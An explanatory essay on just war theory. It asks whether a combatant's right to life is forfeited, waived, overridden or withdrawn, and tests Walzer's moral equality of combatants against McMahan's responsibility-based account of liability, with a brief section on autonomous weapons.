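# Which moral framework should decide when a combatant may be killed

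## What does it mean to say that a combatant's right to life is suspended?

Most people believe that everyone has a right to life and that killing someone on purpose is among the worst things a person can do. Most also believe that at least some soldiers who kill enemy soldiers on purpose do nothing wrong. A common way to reconcile these beliefs is to say that a combatant's right to life is suspended while the war lasts. (A combatant is a member of organised armed forces, or another person taking a direct part in the fighting.) But "suspended" can mean several things, which lead to different conclusions about who may kill whom.

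Suppose an artillery officer watching a road through a drone's camera sees a truck driven by a man in the enemy army's uniform. The officer knows from earlier reports which supply unit the driver belongs to. The driver is taking fuel to a depot forty kilometres behind the front, and there are no civilians nearby. He is not shooting at anyone, may never have done so, and doesn't know he is being watched. The officer orders a strike that kills him. A police officer who did the same to a fuel smuggler would face a murder charge. What could make the artillery officer's order permissible?

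### Forfeited, waived, overridden or withdrawn

One possibility is that the driver has forfeited his right to life, meaning that he lost it through his own conduct without agreeing to lose it. A man who attacks a stranger with a knife does not consent to being shot, but if the stranger shoots him to save her life, he has no complaint against her. Anyone who explains the driver's death this way has to say which conduct made him lose the right, which might be fighting at all or contributing to an unjust war.

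Another possibility is that the driver waived the right by consent, as a boxer waives the right not to be punched. He could have consented expressly, or tacitly, for instance by enlisting under rules that everybody knows. This explanation requires that he really consented, which is hard to claim if he is a conscript.

Or perhaps the driver still has his right to life, but the officer may override it because stopping the fuel does enough good or prevents enough evil. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. They say the officer infringes the driver's right, and reserve "violates" for unjustified killings. The driver is still wronged, even though the officer was right to give the order.

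Finally, the law may have withdrawn the driver's protection because he belongs to an army. He is then a legitimate target, whatever he has done in the army, until he surrenders or falls into enemy hands. This reading best fits the ordinary sense of "suspended", but it explains the least about whether killing him is morally right. Medieval English law withdrew its protection from outlaws, and few people now think that this alone made it right to kill them.

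These accounts differ on whether the driver may shoot back. If he has forfeited his right, he is like the knife attacker, who does not gain a right of self-defence when his victim draws a gun. If the officer is merely overriding that right, the driver has done nothing to lose it, and it is much harder to explain why he may not defend himself. Mutual waivers would allow both of them to shoot, as their legal status does.

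Writers on war do not always keep these explanations apart. Most of the modern debate starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer held that killing in war is permissible only if each victim has, through some act of his own, "surrendered or lost his rights" (quoted in Lazar 2017, *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*). Surrendering a right sounds like waiver and losing one sounds like forfeiture, and each needs its own argument. Override got little attention for a long time. Lazar explains in *War*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Walzer and his critics both confined it to very rare emergencies, such as an imminent Nazi victory in Europe. More recent theorists have given it a larger role because they found it hard to reconcile plausible conclusions about war with a plausible theory of how people lose rights. The explanations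 can also be combined, since some enemy soldiers might have forfeited their rights while others still have rights that the attacker may override.

### Liability and desert

Philosophers call a person liable to be killed if killing them would not wrong them. Liability is always relative to a purpose. The knife attacker is liable to be killed to stop the attack, but once he has dropped the knife and run, killing him would no longer serve that purpose.

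Desert differs from liability. If someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm him even if nobody benefits, as some people believe about punishing murderers. The truck driver may be a kind man who believes what his government has told him and deserves nothing bad, but he could still be liable if his fuel keeps an unjust invasion moving. A soldier in the next truck may have committed a murder before the war and never been punished. Perhaps he deserves to suffer for that, but it has no bearing on whether an enemy artillery officer may kill him. As Lazar writes in the encyclopedia entry, war is not a means of giving people what they deserve. Most philosophers also accept that many soldiers on the unjust side are not to blame for the injustice of their war, so an account of liability that required serious blame would exempt a large part of most armies.

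### Necessity and proportionality

Even if someone is liable, harming him must also be proportionate and necessary, because harm is bad in itself, except perhaps when it is deserved, and so requires a reason that outweighs it. Harm is proportionate if it is not excessive compared with the good it achieves or the threat it averts. It is necessary if no less harmful means would achieve the aim as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, killing someone who is about to kill me is proportionate, but if I could stop her just as well by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

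The proportionality test compares an action with doing nothing about the threat, while the necessity test compares it with the other options that might stop or reduce the threat. Because people have to decide before they know the outcome, both tests use expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

For example, suppose a man comes at a woman with a knife, and there is an 80% chance that he kills her if she does nothing. If she shoots him, he certainly dies and she is safe. If she uses pepper spray, he lives and she has a 5% chance of dying.

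If proportionality were only a matter of counting lives, shooting would be disproportionate, because it kills one person and saves 0.8 of a life on average. Yet hardly anyone believes that the defender must therefore let the attack happen. This suggests that the harms need moral weights, and that harm to the person responsible for the attack weighs less than harm to his victim. Theorists also argue about other weights, such as whether it matters if the agent intends a harm or merely foresees it.

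Necessity would require her to use the spray if it worked as well as the gun. But the spray is slightly less effective, so using it to spare the attacker's life would mean accepting an extra 5% risk to her own. There is no formula for deciding whether she must accept that risk, and much of the disagreement about when soldiers should take risks to spare an enemy has the same structure.

Judging whether killing the driver is proportionate would mean weighing his death against whatever the fuel would have made possible. Its necessity would depend on whether the officer could have cratered the road instead.

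### What the law permits

The laws of war do not require the officer to answer either of those questions in the driver's case. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty for wars between states. Under Article 43, members of a party's armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, and combatants "have the right to participate directly in hostilities". Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

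Read together, these articles give a broad, general permission to attack combatants. A civilian who fires on a patrol loses protection only while he is doing so, whereas a soldier may be attacked even when he is asleep in his barracks. A soldier regains protection if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The Protocol's proportionality rule and its detailed rules on precautions concern harm to civilians, and Lazar summarises the traditional principles as placing no limit on killing combatants as such. Other rules restrict the manner of killing. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, lists the ban on causing combatants unnecessary suffering among the cardinal principles of humanitarian law.

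The driver's cause makes no difference here. Under the Protocol's preamble, its rules apply regardless of the causes the parties espouse, so an aggressor's soldiers have the same permission as its victim's. Scholars disagree about what kind of permission this is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War*, Lazar reports a rival reading by the legal philosopher Adil Haque, on which fighting in an unjust war is not a crime under the law but is not made lawful by it either. The international lawyer William Schabas likewise writes that humanitarian law "tolerates" the taking of life in armed conflict, which is much weaker than approving of it.

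The treaty rules for civil wars do not use the word "combatant". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this is mainly because states do not want to give anyone a right to fight government forces. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that armed groups must still obey humanitarian law. So legally, the equal permission that philosophers argue about belongs to wars between states.

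Under human rights law, the driver's legal right to life is, strictly speaking, never suspended. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life. The Covenant lets a state set some rights aside in a national emergency, but not the right to life. In the nuclear weapons proceedings, the International Court of Justice rejected some states' argument that the Covenant was meant for peacetime, and held that the right to life applies in hostilities too. However, whether a killing in war is "arbitrary" depends on the more specialised law of armed conflict, and a strike that complies with that law does not normally count as arbitrary.

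The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, took a similar position in its General Comment No. 36, adopted in October 2018 to replace two earlier comments (Todeschini 2019, *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36*). The Committee wrote that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law is "in general, not arbitrary", but added that states should in general disclose their criteria for such attacks, including whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

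The Committee went further than the Court and said that a state that commits aggression and thereby causes deaths automatically violates Article 6. If the officer serves the aggressor, she has broken no rule of the Protocol, but her state has violated the right to life by waging the war in which the driver died. The law therefore separates the soldier's permission from the state's wrong, and philosophers disagree in large part about whether morality can do the same.

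### Judging an act and designing a rule

Part of that disagreement arises because some people ask what the officer may do to this driver now, given the moral reasons that apply to her, while others ask what rules should govern everyone who fights. Lazar calls these the interactional and institutionalist approaches.

The answers can differ without contradiction. Almost all soldiers believe their own side is in the right. If the law imposed stricter limits on the side in the wrong, each army would assume the limits applied to the other, and neither would follow them. Lazar considers this a sufficient practical reason for the law to treat both sides alike. But it has no bearing on whether the driver was wronged. The best available rule can still permit some wrongful killings, much as a statute of limitations lets some guilty people go free.

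We also cannot settle the rules first and leave the morality of individual acts for later. Someone who wants the laws of war to minimise harm has to decide whether all harm counts or only wrongful harm. If all harm counts equally, the best rules might permit a genocide that happened to reduce the total number of deaths. To rule that out, they need some idea of which killings are wrong before there are any rules. Lazar thinks a third question has had too little attention, which is what a soldier should do when the law permits something that morality forbids.

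### Three kinds of moral theory, and two refusals

The theories that compete to answer these questions belong mostly to three families.

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. In the direct version, the officer should compare the expected good and bad results of the strike with those of her alternatives. In the indirect version, she should follow whichever rules would have the best results in the long run.

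Deontologists hold that some acts wrong people even when they do more good than harm. Lazar's example is harvesting an unwilling person's organs to save several others, which treats that person as a source of spare parts. On this view, the officer needs an explanation of why killing the driver is different or, if it isn't, why it is still justified.

Contractualists justify rules by an agreement that states or their citizens have actually made, or would make on fair terms. They therefore ask what soldiers and states could reasonably accept from one another before any of them knows which war is coming.

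Direct consequentialists and most deontologists start from the individual act, while indirect consequentialists and contractualists usually start from the rules. Some of their disagreements about killing in war are about which of these to start from.

Two further positions reject just war theory, which tries to justify some killing in war while limiting it. Realists about war deny that morality applies once the fighting starts, so the officer's order needs no moral justification. Pacifists think that morality does apply and that no plausible version of it could permit what wars involve. Lazar reports that few philosophers find realism compelling, and he takes pacifism to be the serious challenge. Objecting that pacifism would make every war wrong does not refute it, because pacifists already accept that conclusion.

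### When a weapon selects the target

So far, a person has looked at the driver and decided that he should die. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) calls such weapons "out of the loop". It distinguishes them from "in the loop" weapons, which do nothing until a person acts, and "on the loop" weapons, which do some of the work themselves but where a person can step in at any time.

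The definition remains contested, and the boundaries are less clear than the labels suggest. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area looks supervised because its commander can switch it off. The entry still counts it as autonomous, because it both selects and engages targets and a person watching it could rarely react in time. The entry puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome in the same class, so existing weapons already meet the technical definition. But those two mainly shoot at incoming missiles and rockets, so they do not raise the problem of the driver.

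With a weapon that searched for and attacked trucks on its own, the commander would approve a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon's sensors and software would determine which driver died. The UN Human Rights Committee took the view that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. Forfeiture, waiver and override all depend on facts about the person who is killed or about what his death would achieve, and the commander would have to rely on those facts holding for someone she had never seen.

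## Do soldiers lose the right to life simply by fighting?

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that soldiers lose their right to life by taking part in a war. On his view, the truck driver and the artillery officer who ordered his death both lost that right, regardless of which of them is fighting for the aggressor. This is close to the legal position, which Walzer wanted to show is also morally right.

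### Walzer's argument

As Lazar reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

1. Everyone starts out with rights to life and liberty.
2. A legitimate act of war does not violate the rights of the people at whom it is aimed, so soldiers may aim to kill only people who no longer have them.
3. All combatants lose these rights "simply by fighting".
4. Everybody else keeps them.

If soldiers lose their right to life simply by fighting, the ban on attacking civilians follows, because civilians still have that right. The moral equality of combatants also follows. This is the view that combatants on both sides may kill each other, whatever they fight for, if they keep to the rules of conduct. A soldier who attacks only enemy combatants violates nobody's rights, because the people he attacks have lost theirs. This holds for both just combatants, whose side's war is justified, and unjust combatants,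 whose side's war is not.

In Walzer's view, soldiers may also shoot back. Barry and Christie explain in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that Walzer treats the permission to kill as a privilege, not a claim, so nobody has a duty to let the soldier exercise it. Similarly, a bidder at an auction may try to win, but the other bidders don't have to let him. Walzer's critics reply that a soldier who had really lost his right to life would have no more right to shoot back than the man with the knife.

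Killing civilians as a side effect needs a further justification, because they have not lost their right to life. Walzer allows soldiers to kill them unintentionally if the harm is proportionate, arguing that otherwise nobody could fight a war. As Lazar says, this assumes that fighting a war can be permissible, which pacifists deny.

Walzer's test case is Erwin Rommel, the German general who burned Hitler's order of October 1942 to kill enemy soldiers found behind German lines. Walzer is sure that Rommel deserves praise for this, but thinks the praise would be very odd unless we also refused to blame him for Hitler's wars. If Rommel were to blame for them, Walzer reasons, all of his fighting would be murder, and he would be like a man who breaks into a house and kills only some of the people inside.

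Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who has done most to challenge Walzer, more or less accepts that comparison. In an interview for The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* (2016), he likens Rommel to a burglar with a code against torturing the pets. McMahan stops short of calling Rommel a murderer, since Rommel believed he was doing his duty. But he thinks that Rommel acted wrongly every time he led tanks into battle, and that sparing prisoners only made him less bad than other Nazi commanders. This view seems coherent, so the praise for Rommel does not prove what Walzer wanted it to.

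The argument therefore depends on the third step, that people lose the right to life by fighting. Walzer gives two reasons for this. Soldiers are dangerous to other people, and a soldier "has allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man", which sounds more like consent. Either reason can apply without the other, since a new recruit may have consented without yet being dangerous to anybody, and someone fighting off a kidnapper is dangerous without having consented to anything.

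### Does being dangerous cost someone the right to life?

McMahan asks us to imagine a murderer who is killing innocent people and a police officer who can stop him only by shooting him. The officer is a lethal threat to the murderer. If posing a lethal threat were enough to lose the right to life, he would do her no wrong by shooting first, but hardly anyone believes that.

The same problem arises in war. Lazar's example is the Peshmerga, the Kurdish fighters who tried to rescue Yazidis from genocide by Islamic State. They endangered the Islamic State fighters, so if posing a danger is enough to lose the right to life, they lost the right not to be killed by the people carrying out the genocide. The Open University gives the example of the Jewish fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto, who in 1943 did everything they could to threaten the lives of the German soldiers sent to round them up. It is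 hard to see how that gave the soldiers a moral right to kill them.

Walzer agrees about cases outside war. He says that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for her gun cannot plead self-defence. He thinks war is different because the robber did not have to rob the bank, whereas states use law, force and persuasion to make soldiers fight. But whether the robber had a choice does not affect whether the guard has lost her rights. Suppose a gang had forced him to rob the bank by kidnapping his children. We would blame him much less, but the guard would still have done nothing to lose her right to life.

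Being dangerous also doesn't distinguish soldiers from everyone else. In an earlier draft of their chapter, Barry and Christie report McMahan's examples of a military cadet who will soon go to the front and a scientist whose work could greatly help the war effort. Both are threats in the ordinary sense, while some soldiers have jobs that threaten nobody. Even our truck driver is a threat only if supplying the means of attack counts as threatening, and then the civilians who refined his fuel may be threats too. McMahan concludes that Walzer really bases the loss of rights on belonging to an army, not on anything the individual soldier does.

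### Have soldiers agreed to be targets?

Many soldiers plainly don't consent to being attacked. If they did, as boxers do, it wouldn't matter that posing a danger is not enough to make them lose the right to life. McMahan thinks it absurd to suppose that people forced to take up arms by an invasion have agreed, even implicitly, that the invaders may kill them. They know they are running a risk, but that isn't consent, just as someone who knowingly walks through a dangerous neighbourhood hasn't agreed to be mugged.

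Just combatants also have no reason to agree to a mutual waiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that unjust combatants would benefit from one, because it would permit them to kill people they otherwise may not kill. But a Peshmerga fighter may already kill the men committing genocide in order to stop them, so he would give up his right to life and gain nothing in return.

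Even if a soldier did consent to being attacked, it would not follow that his enemies may fight. Most of us think it wrong for one man to kill another in a duel, even when both have consented to it. Besides, an invading army kills defenders to conquer a country, and the defenders cannot consent to conquest on behalf of everyone who lives there.

Walzer's account also contains a tension. He treats soldiers as free enough to have allowed themselves to become dangerous, but not free enough for the war to be their fault. The more he stresses conscription, fear and youth, the less we can infer from their presence at the front about what they have accepted. His brief remark will not support equality for all combatants. More careful versions of the consent argument rely on volunteering, or on a fair convention between states, and need separate assessment.

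### What is an unjust victory worth?

Another objection works even if we accept everything Walzer says about soldiers. Lazar calls it the simplest and most telling, and credits it to McMahan (1994), David Rodin (2002) and Thomas Hurka (2005).

Practically every war kills civilians as a side effect, and Walzer agrees that these deaths must be proportionate to what the attack achieves. Suppose that, during Iraq's attempt to take Kuwait's territory and oil, shelling a Kuwaiti position would also kill five civilians nearby. A coalition commander planning a similar attack could weigh five deaths against the liberation of Kuwait. The Iraqi commander's attack would only advance the conquest, which is itself a harm, so no number of civilian deaths could be proportionate to it. If he can't fight without killing civilians, he can't fight permissibly, even if every enemy soldier has lost the right to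 life.

The obvious reply is that the law compares civilian harm with military advantage, which either side can gain. McMahan answers that the value of military advantage depends on what the army will use it for. Hurka similarly argues that a level of civilian harm that was acceptable in fighting a genocidal enemy in the Second World War might not have been acceptable in the Falklands. That difference is difficult to explain without mentioning what the wars were about.

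The objection has limits. Hurka notes that it would not apply to a war fought entirely away from civilians, perhaps a purely naval one. McMahan also allows that unjust combatants may sometimes stop just combatants from doing something terrible. He thinks a Japanese pilot would have been justified in shooting down the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. In the encyclopedia entry, Lazar goes further and argues that when an unjust combatant's attack protects comrades or fellow citizens, that protection can sometimes be a great enough good to make some civilian deaths proportionate. If he is right, some attacks by unjust combatants are permissible, but this falls well short of a general permission to fight for any cause.

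The objection shows that the Iraqi commander wrongs the five civilians, but not that he wrongs the enemy soldiers he is aiming at. Hurka accepts the objection and still believes that soldiers are moral equals when it comes to killing one another. To reject that view, one needs the cases of the police officer and the Peshmerga.

### Ignorance and coercion

Much of the appeal of Walzer's view comes from his description of ordinary soldiers as "poor sods, just like me", caught in a war they did not make. Most believe what their government tells them. Walzer cites Francisco de Vitoria, the sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, who held that subjects in doubt about a war must fight, because the state would be in grave danger if it had to convince each of them first. Other soldiers are conscripts so young that they hardly make a moral decision at all. Lazar suggests that Walzer may be making a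 point about hypocrisy, since soldiers on either side cannot decently blame their opponents for acting on motives they share. Arguably, it is also largely luck whether a soldier's country is in the right.

All this may be true without making the killing permissible. If I hand someone a drink that I couldn't have known was poisoned, nobody should blame me, but I have still done something wrong. McMahan mainly objects that Walzer slides from saying that soldiers are not to blame to saying that they may fight. He adds that moral equality is supposed to cover even a soldier who correctly believes that his war is unjust, and who therefore can't plead ignorance. Barry and Christie note that Walzer sympathises with General Eisenhower, who refused to receive a captured German general because of the cause the man had served. If soldiers were never responsible for their cause, Eisenhower would have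 had no grounds for refusing.

Barry and Christie think that honest mistakes matter more than McMahan allows. They cite *People v. Young*, a 1962 New York case in which Young saw two middle-aged men struggling with a youth, reasonably took it for an assault and went to help. The men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them suffered a broken leg. Young did what we would want a decent person to do on the evidence he had, and Barry and Christie find it odd to say that he lost his rights against serious harm by doing so. It might be just as odd to say this of an indoctrinated North Korean soldier who has every reason to believe that his country is under attack.

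Barry and Christie claim that some just and unjust combatants may both keep the right to life. That would make them equals, but not in Walzer's sense, because neither gets a licence to kill the other. Their view makes war harder to justify, since if the just side purposely killed an unjust combatant who kept this right, it would seriously wrong him.

Jonathan Quong offers a case against the view that blamelessly deceived soldiers keep their right to life. A regime flawlessly deceives some young soldiers into believing that a village of innocent civilians is a terrorist camp, and they prepare to shell it. Peacekeepers can save the villagers only by killing the soldiers. If the soldiers have lost no rights, it seems the peacekeepers may kill them only if fewer soldiers than villagers would die, and that looks too strict. Barry and Christie reply that our reaction comes partly from the villagers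 being defenceless, and that anyone ought to realise that destroying a whole village is disproportionate. They expect the reaction to weaken if the potential victims are also soldiers. It probably does, but I doubt it would disappear for many people.

### Do armies change the rules?

Some philosophers think these comparisons with police officers and robbers miss a special feature of war, that people fight as members of groups. In a 2006 reply to McMahan, Walzer called war "a coercively collectivizing enterprise" that makes it impossible to attend to each person's moral standing. That may well be so, but even if a soldier cannot find out whether his enemy has lost the right to life, the enemy may still have it.

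Christopher Kutz offers a more developed version. He argues that when people join their wills in a political project, this changes the moral character of what each of them does, and the group can permit its members to use violence that none of them may use as a private person. He limits this to groups that aim to create or restore a political order, and he excludes criminal wars. Barry and Christie object that a political order can itself be criminal, so the limit doesn't exclude much. A deeper difficulty is explaining how a group could create such a permission. If ten neighbours vote that one of them may burn down an eleventh's house, the vote gives him no right to do it, because the house doesn't belong to them.

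Noam Zohar believes that in private self-defence we may kill only people who bear some guilt, and that most enemy soldiers bear none. He thinks we may still kill them in war because they belong to a nation that is collectively an aggressor. The encyclopedia entry lists Zohar as a defender of moral equality, whereas Barry and Christie count him as a critic. On their account of his argument, "critic" seems right, since normally only one side is the aggressor.

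Zohar's view also has trouble with individual members. Some observers claim that Werner Heisenberg deliberately slowed Germany's work on an atomic bomb. Suppose he did, and suppose he counted as part of the German war effort. Zohar would then have to say that Heisenberg was a legitimate target because of a project he was sabotaging. If we exempt him because of what he did, it is hard to see why we shouldn't consider what other members did too.

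### What is left of Walzer's view

Soldiers do not lose the right to life simply by fighting, so there is no general moral equality of combatants. Walzer's case for protecting civilians is stronger. Lazar agrees with him that almost all civilians keep their rights to life and that this is why soldiers may not attack them. But harmlessness can't fully explain why civilians keep these rights, because some civilians aren't harmless. Walzer's critics also have difficulty explaining why civilians who contribute to an unjust war keep their rights.

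Walzer was also right that the rules of war matter for both sides. An unjust combatant who spares prisoners and civilians does less wrong than one who kills them, so he has a moral reason to obey the rules even though he ought not to be fighting. The practical reasons for giving both sides the same legal rights also still hold.

Walzer requires that anyone intentionally killed in war have lost the right to life, and this requirement is the hardest part to assess. McMahan keeps it but looks for a better account of how people lose the right, based on their responsibility for unjust threats. Lazar drops the requirement because he thinks many soldiers, even on the unjust side, contribute too little to have lost the right, so a defensible war will involve intentionally killing some people who still have it.

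The artillery officer therefore cannot tell from the driver's uniform alone whether he has lost his right to life. He has done nothing to lose it if he is helping to defend his country against aggression by hers. If his country is the aggressor, she still needs to know why driving a fuel truck would make him lose that right.

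## Is a combatant liable only if responsible for an unjust threat?

If fighting doesn't by itself cost the truck driver his right to life, perhaps contributing to an unjust threat does. Most of Walzer's critics defend some version of this idea and test it on cases of private self-defence. They disagree about how closely a person must be connected to the threat. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it enough that the person will otherwise violate someone's right. Defenders of the culpability account say that he must be to blame for the threat. McMahan requires more than Thomson did but less than blame. His "The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing" (2005) compares the three accounts. Its cases are strange because they have to separate things that normally go together, such as causing a threat and being to blame for it.

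### The falling man and the unloaded gun

In a case adapted from Thomson, you are lying on a deck with your leg in traction when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above you. He will crush you to death and survive unless you impale him on your sun umbrella. Most people think you may do it. On Thomson's account, you may because the man is about to violate your right not to be killed, so he has no right that you not kill him. She thinks it doesn't matter that he isn't to blame, or even acting.

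But the falling man may not be violating anyone's rights, because a right constrains how other people act and he has no control over where he lands. Nobody thinks that a boulder or a charging tiger violates rights. If only someone exercising agency can violate a right, Thomson's account doesn't cover the falling man. McMahan accepts this conclusion. He thinks that killing the man would wrong him, and admits that most people disagree.

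Victor Tadros can treat such people as liable without claiming that they violate anything. *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) illustrates his approach with an unconscious man whom a tornado flings at a bystander. If the man could act, he would have a duty to accept some harm to avoid injuring her. Since he can't act, others may impose that harm on him, although he has forfeited no right. Whether this would justify impaling the man who falls from the cliff depends on how much harm the duty requires him to accept. Most of us would agree that we have a duty to suffer a broken arm rather than crush a stranger, but a duty to die is much less obvious.

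The culpability account exempts the falling man, but it is hard to reconcile with the case of a villain who aims at you and slowly squeezes the trigger. You both reasonably but wrongly believe that his gun is loaded, and you shoot him first. You don't seem to have wronged him, yet he was not culpable for any threat to your life, because there was none.

One could widen the account to cover culpable attempts, but McMahan shows how hard it would be to limit the wider account. Suppose that a second villain is about to shoot you through a basement window while the first is still clicking his empty gun. You can block the shot only by shooting the first villain so that he slumps in front of the window. McMahan thinks you may. But if the first villain's murderous intention makes him liable, it is unclear why it would matter if he had made his attempt this morning instead, or a year ago against someone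 else. And if we may use his body to stop a bullet, it is hard to see why we may not use his organs for transplants.

McMahan finds no principled place to draw the line, and concludes that a person is liable only if he is causally responsible for an actual threat. He supports this with a case of two careful drivers who impose the same risk on each other. If one car goes out of control, only its driver is liable, although both made the same choice. The man with the unloaded gun then seems not to be liable, and you are excused for killing him but not justified. This result is awkward, especially when applied to soldiers who never fire their weapons.

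### The conscientious driver

McMahan also thinks that people can be liable without being culpable. His example is a motorist who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. Through a freak mechanical failure, the car veers towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. The motorist is not to blame, but he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that driving carried a tiny risk to other people. Since one of the two must die, McMahan thinks it is fairer for the motorist to die.

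He concedes that the difference in responsibility between the motorist and the pedestrian is slight. If they could divide the harm, the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury to save the motorist's life. Such a small difference settles who should die only because they can't divide a death.

McMahan derives his criterion from such cases. A person is liable to defensive killing if he bears "moral responsibility, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm". A harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. Objective justification depends on the facts, including facts that the agent couldn't have known. The motorist acted reasonably on his evidence, but driving a car that is about to kill someone is not objectively justifiable. McMahan thinks this holds even for an ambulance driver on the way to an accident.

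A person can be responsible for a threat without posing it himself. McMahan imagines an official whose dishonest legal arguments made it possible for a government to torture suspects. He thinks an innocent suspect may harm the official if that would prevent her torture. A murderer's mother isn't liable in the same way, because giving birth to him is not the right sort of cause of what he later does. McMahan doesn't give a general account of which causes are the right sort, though the liability of munitions workers and voters depends heavily on it.

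The criterion also requires that the risk of harm be foreseeable. Suppose a villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that pressing "send" will detonate a bomb tied to you. The man, who is of sound mind, is about to make a call voluntarily. McMahan once thought that anyone who causes harm by voluntary action is at least partly responsible for it, but this case changed his mind. The man isn't responsible, because he couldn't have known that the call was dangerous. McMahan therefore requires either that the action be of a type known to impose a risk of significant harm, or that the agent ought to have foreseen a non-negligible risk in the circumstances.

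It is hard to say what separates the motorist from the phone user. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, compares the motorist with a homeowner whose light switch will, by an extraordinary coincidence, kill his neighbour. Whether "foreseeable" means unsurprising or merely conceivable, it doesn't distinguish these cases, because both deaths were surprising but conceivable. A numerical threshold doesn't help much, because the size of a risk depends on how we classify the activity. For example, the risk an experienced owner imposes by walking a gentle dog depends on whether we classify the activity as dog walking or as careful dog walking.

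Burri's solution is to call an activity foreseeably risk-imposing if we may do it only while observing certain duties of care. Motorists have such duties, unlike people switching on lights. The harm must also come from a danger that those duties exist to prevent, so a motorist isn't responsible if the sound of his engine gives a heart patient a fatal shock. This solution seems reasonable, and soldiers plainly meet the condition. Even a deceived soldier who shoots at someone knows that he poses a threat. McMahan makes the same point about a frightened householder who mistakes a visitor for an escaped murderer and attacks him.

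### Is it fair to hold a careful person liable?

Kimberly Ferzan and David Rodin both object that the motorist did everything that could morally be required of him, so it is hard to see how he could have forfeited his life.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, replies with the case of an injured hiker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. The hiker acts permissibly but still has to pay for the window. The example shows that people can be liable for harm they cause permissibly, but having to pay for a window is much less serious than being killed, and Bazargan himself does not think that the motorist is liable to be killed.

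On his view, people are liable only to harm that reflects how responsible they are. Someone who is 5% responsible for a threatened death might be liable to no more harm than someone who is fully to blame for trying to break a person's wrist. The pedestrian may still kill the motorist, but any harm beyond what the motorist is liable to needs a lesser-evil justification.

Bazargan uses invented figures to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the motorist's slight responsibility makes him liable to half the harm of death. If he would lose 60 years of life by dying, the loss of 30 of those years still has to be justified. A lesser-evil justification normally requires preventing far more harm than one inflicts. If the ratio is ten to one, killing him would have to save 300 years of life, but the pedestrian has only 60 to lose. Bazargan therefore discounts harm to the person who bears some responsibility.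 With these figures, the discount would have to be at least 80% to justify the killing. He argues that it is fairer for the person who took the risk to bear the loss. Other theorists give the same reason for calling the motorist liable, but on Bazargan's account the motorist is still wronged.

Jonathan Quong has a different objection to basing liability on responsibility. He thinks liability depends on whether someone treats another person as though she lacked basic rights, even if he has good evidence that she lacks them. As Bazargan explains, this makes the householder liable, because he deliberately attacks his visitor, but not the motorist, who never acts as if pedestrians had no right to life. On this account, a sincerely deceived rifleman looks liable when he shoots at just combatants. The implication for our truck driver, who shoots at nobody, is less clear.

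Quong also argues against the idea that less culpable people are liable to less harm. In his example, Carl threatens to break Albert's legs unless Albert cuts off Betty's. The threat reduces Albert's culpability, but surely Betty may kill him if that is the only way to stop him. Bazargan answers that a fully culpable attacker might be liable to something worse than death, so Albert can be liable to less than Carl and still be liable to be killed.

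Burri thinks it can be fair to make people bear the costs of their risky choices, but only if they knew what those costs were, had reasonable alternatives and chose against a background of fair opportunities. She writes about motorists, but conscripts are even less likely to meet these conditions. A young man who believes his government's account of the war and will be executed if he deserts has hardly accepted the risk on fair terms. Burri suggests that if the same things make people liable in just and unjust societies, the basis of liability is probably culpability. This would exempt a great many soldiers, so it doesn't much help anyone who wants to justify fighting a just war.

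### The tactical bomber

McMahan also claims that justification defeats liability. If someone is objectively justified in posing a threat, he keeps his right to life, even if he threatens innocent people. Combatants on the just side need this protection, because almost any army that fights will kill some civilians.

In his test case, a pilot fighting in a just war has orders to bomb a military facility on the enemy's border. The explosion will kill some civilians in the neutral country next door, but the facility is important enough to make their deaths proportionate. The civilians learn of the mission too late to flee, but they have an anti-aircraft gun. He asks whether they may shoot the pilot down.

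Most people would say that the civilians may kill the pilot in self-defence. McMahan agrees, although he thinks the pilot isn't liable. The pilot will wrong the civilians, because they have done nothing to lose their rights, and McMahan thinks people need not always submit to being wronged, even by someone who is justified. But the civilians would also wrong the pilot by killing him, so he may defend himself by killing them first. Other people must not interfere on either side.

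McMahan's view fits many people's reactions to the pilot, but it allows you to kill a pilot who is doing the right thing while forbidding you to kill a man who is falling on you through no fault of his own. McMahan explains that the falling man does not wrong you, because he isn't exercising agency. It is hard to believe that this makes killing him harder to justify than killing the pilot.

Uwe Steinhoff replies that just combatants who kill innocent people are liable to attack even if the killing is justified. The victims still have their right to life, which he thinks is enough to make the person about to kill them a legitimate target. If he is right, much of a just army could be liable at one time or another, especially bomber crews and artillery units.

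McMahan's main argument against this view is that a liable person has no right of self-defence, but the pilot seems to have one. That intuition isn't very firm, because it would be odd for the pilot to complain that the civilians had wronged him by shooting at a plane that was about to kill them.

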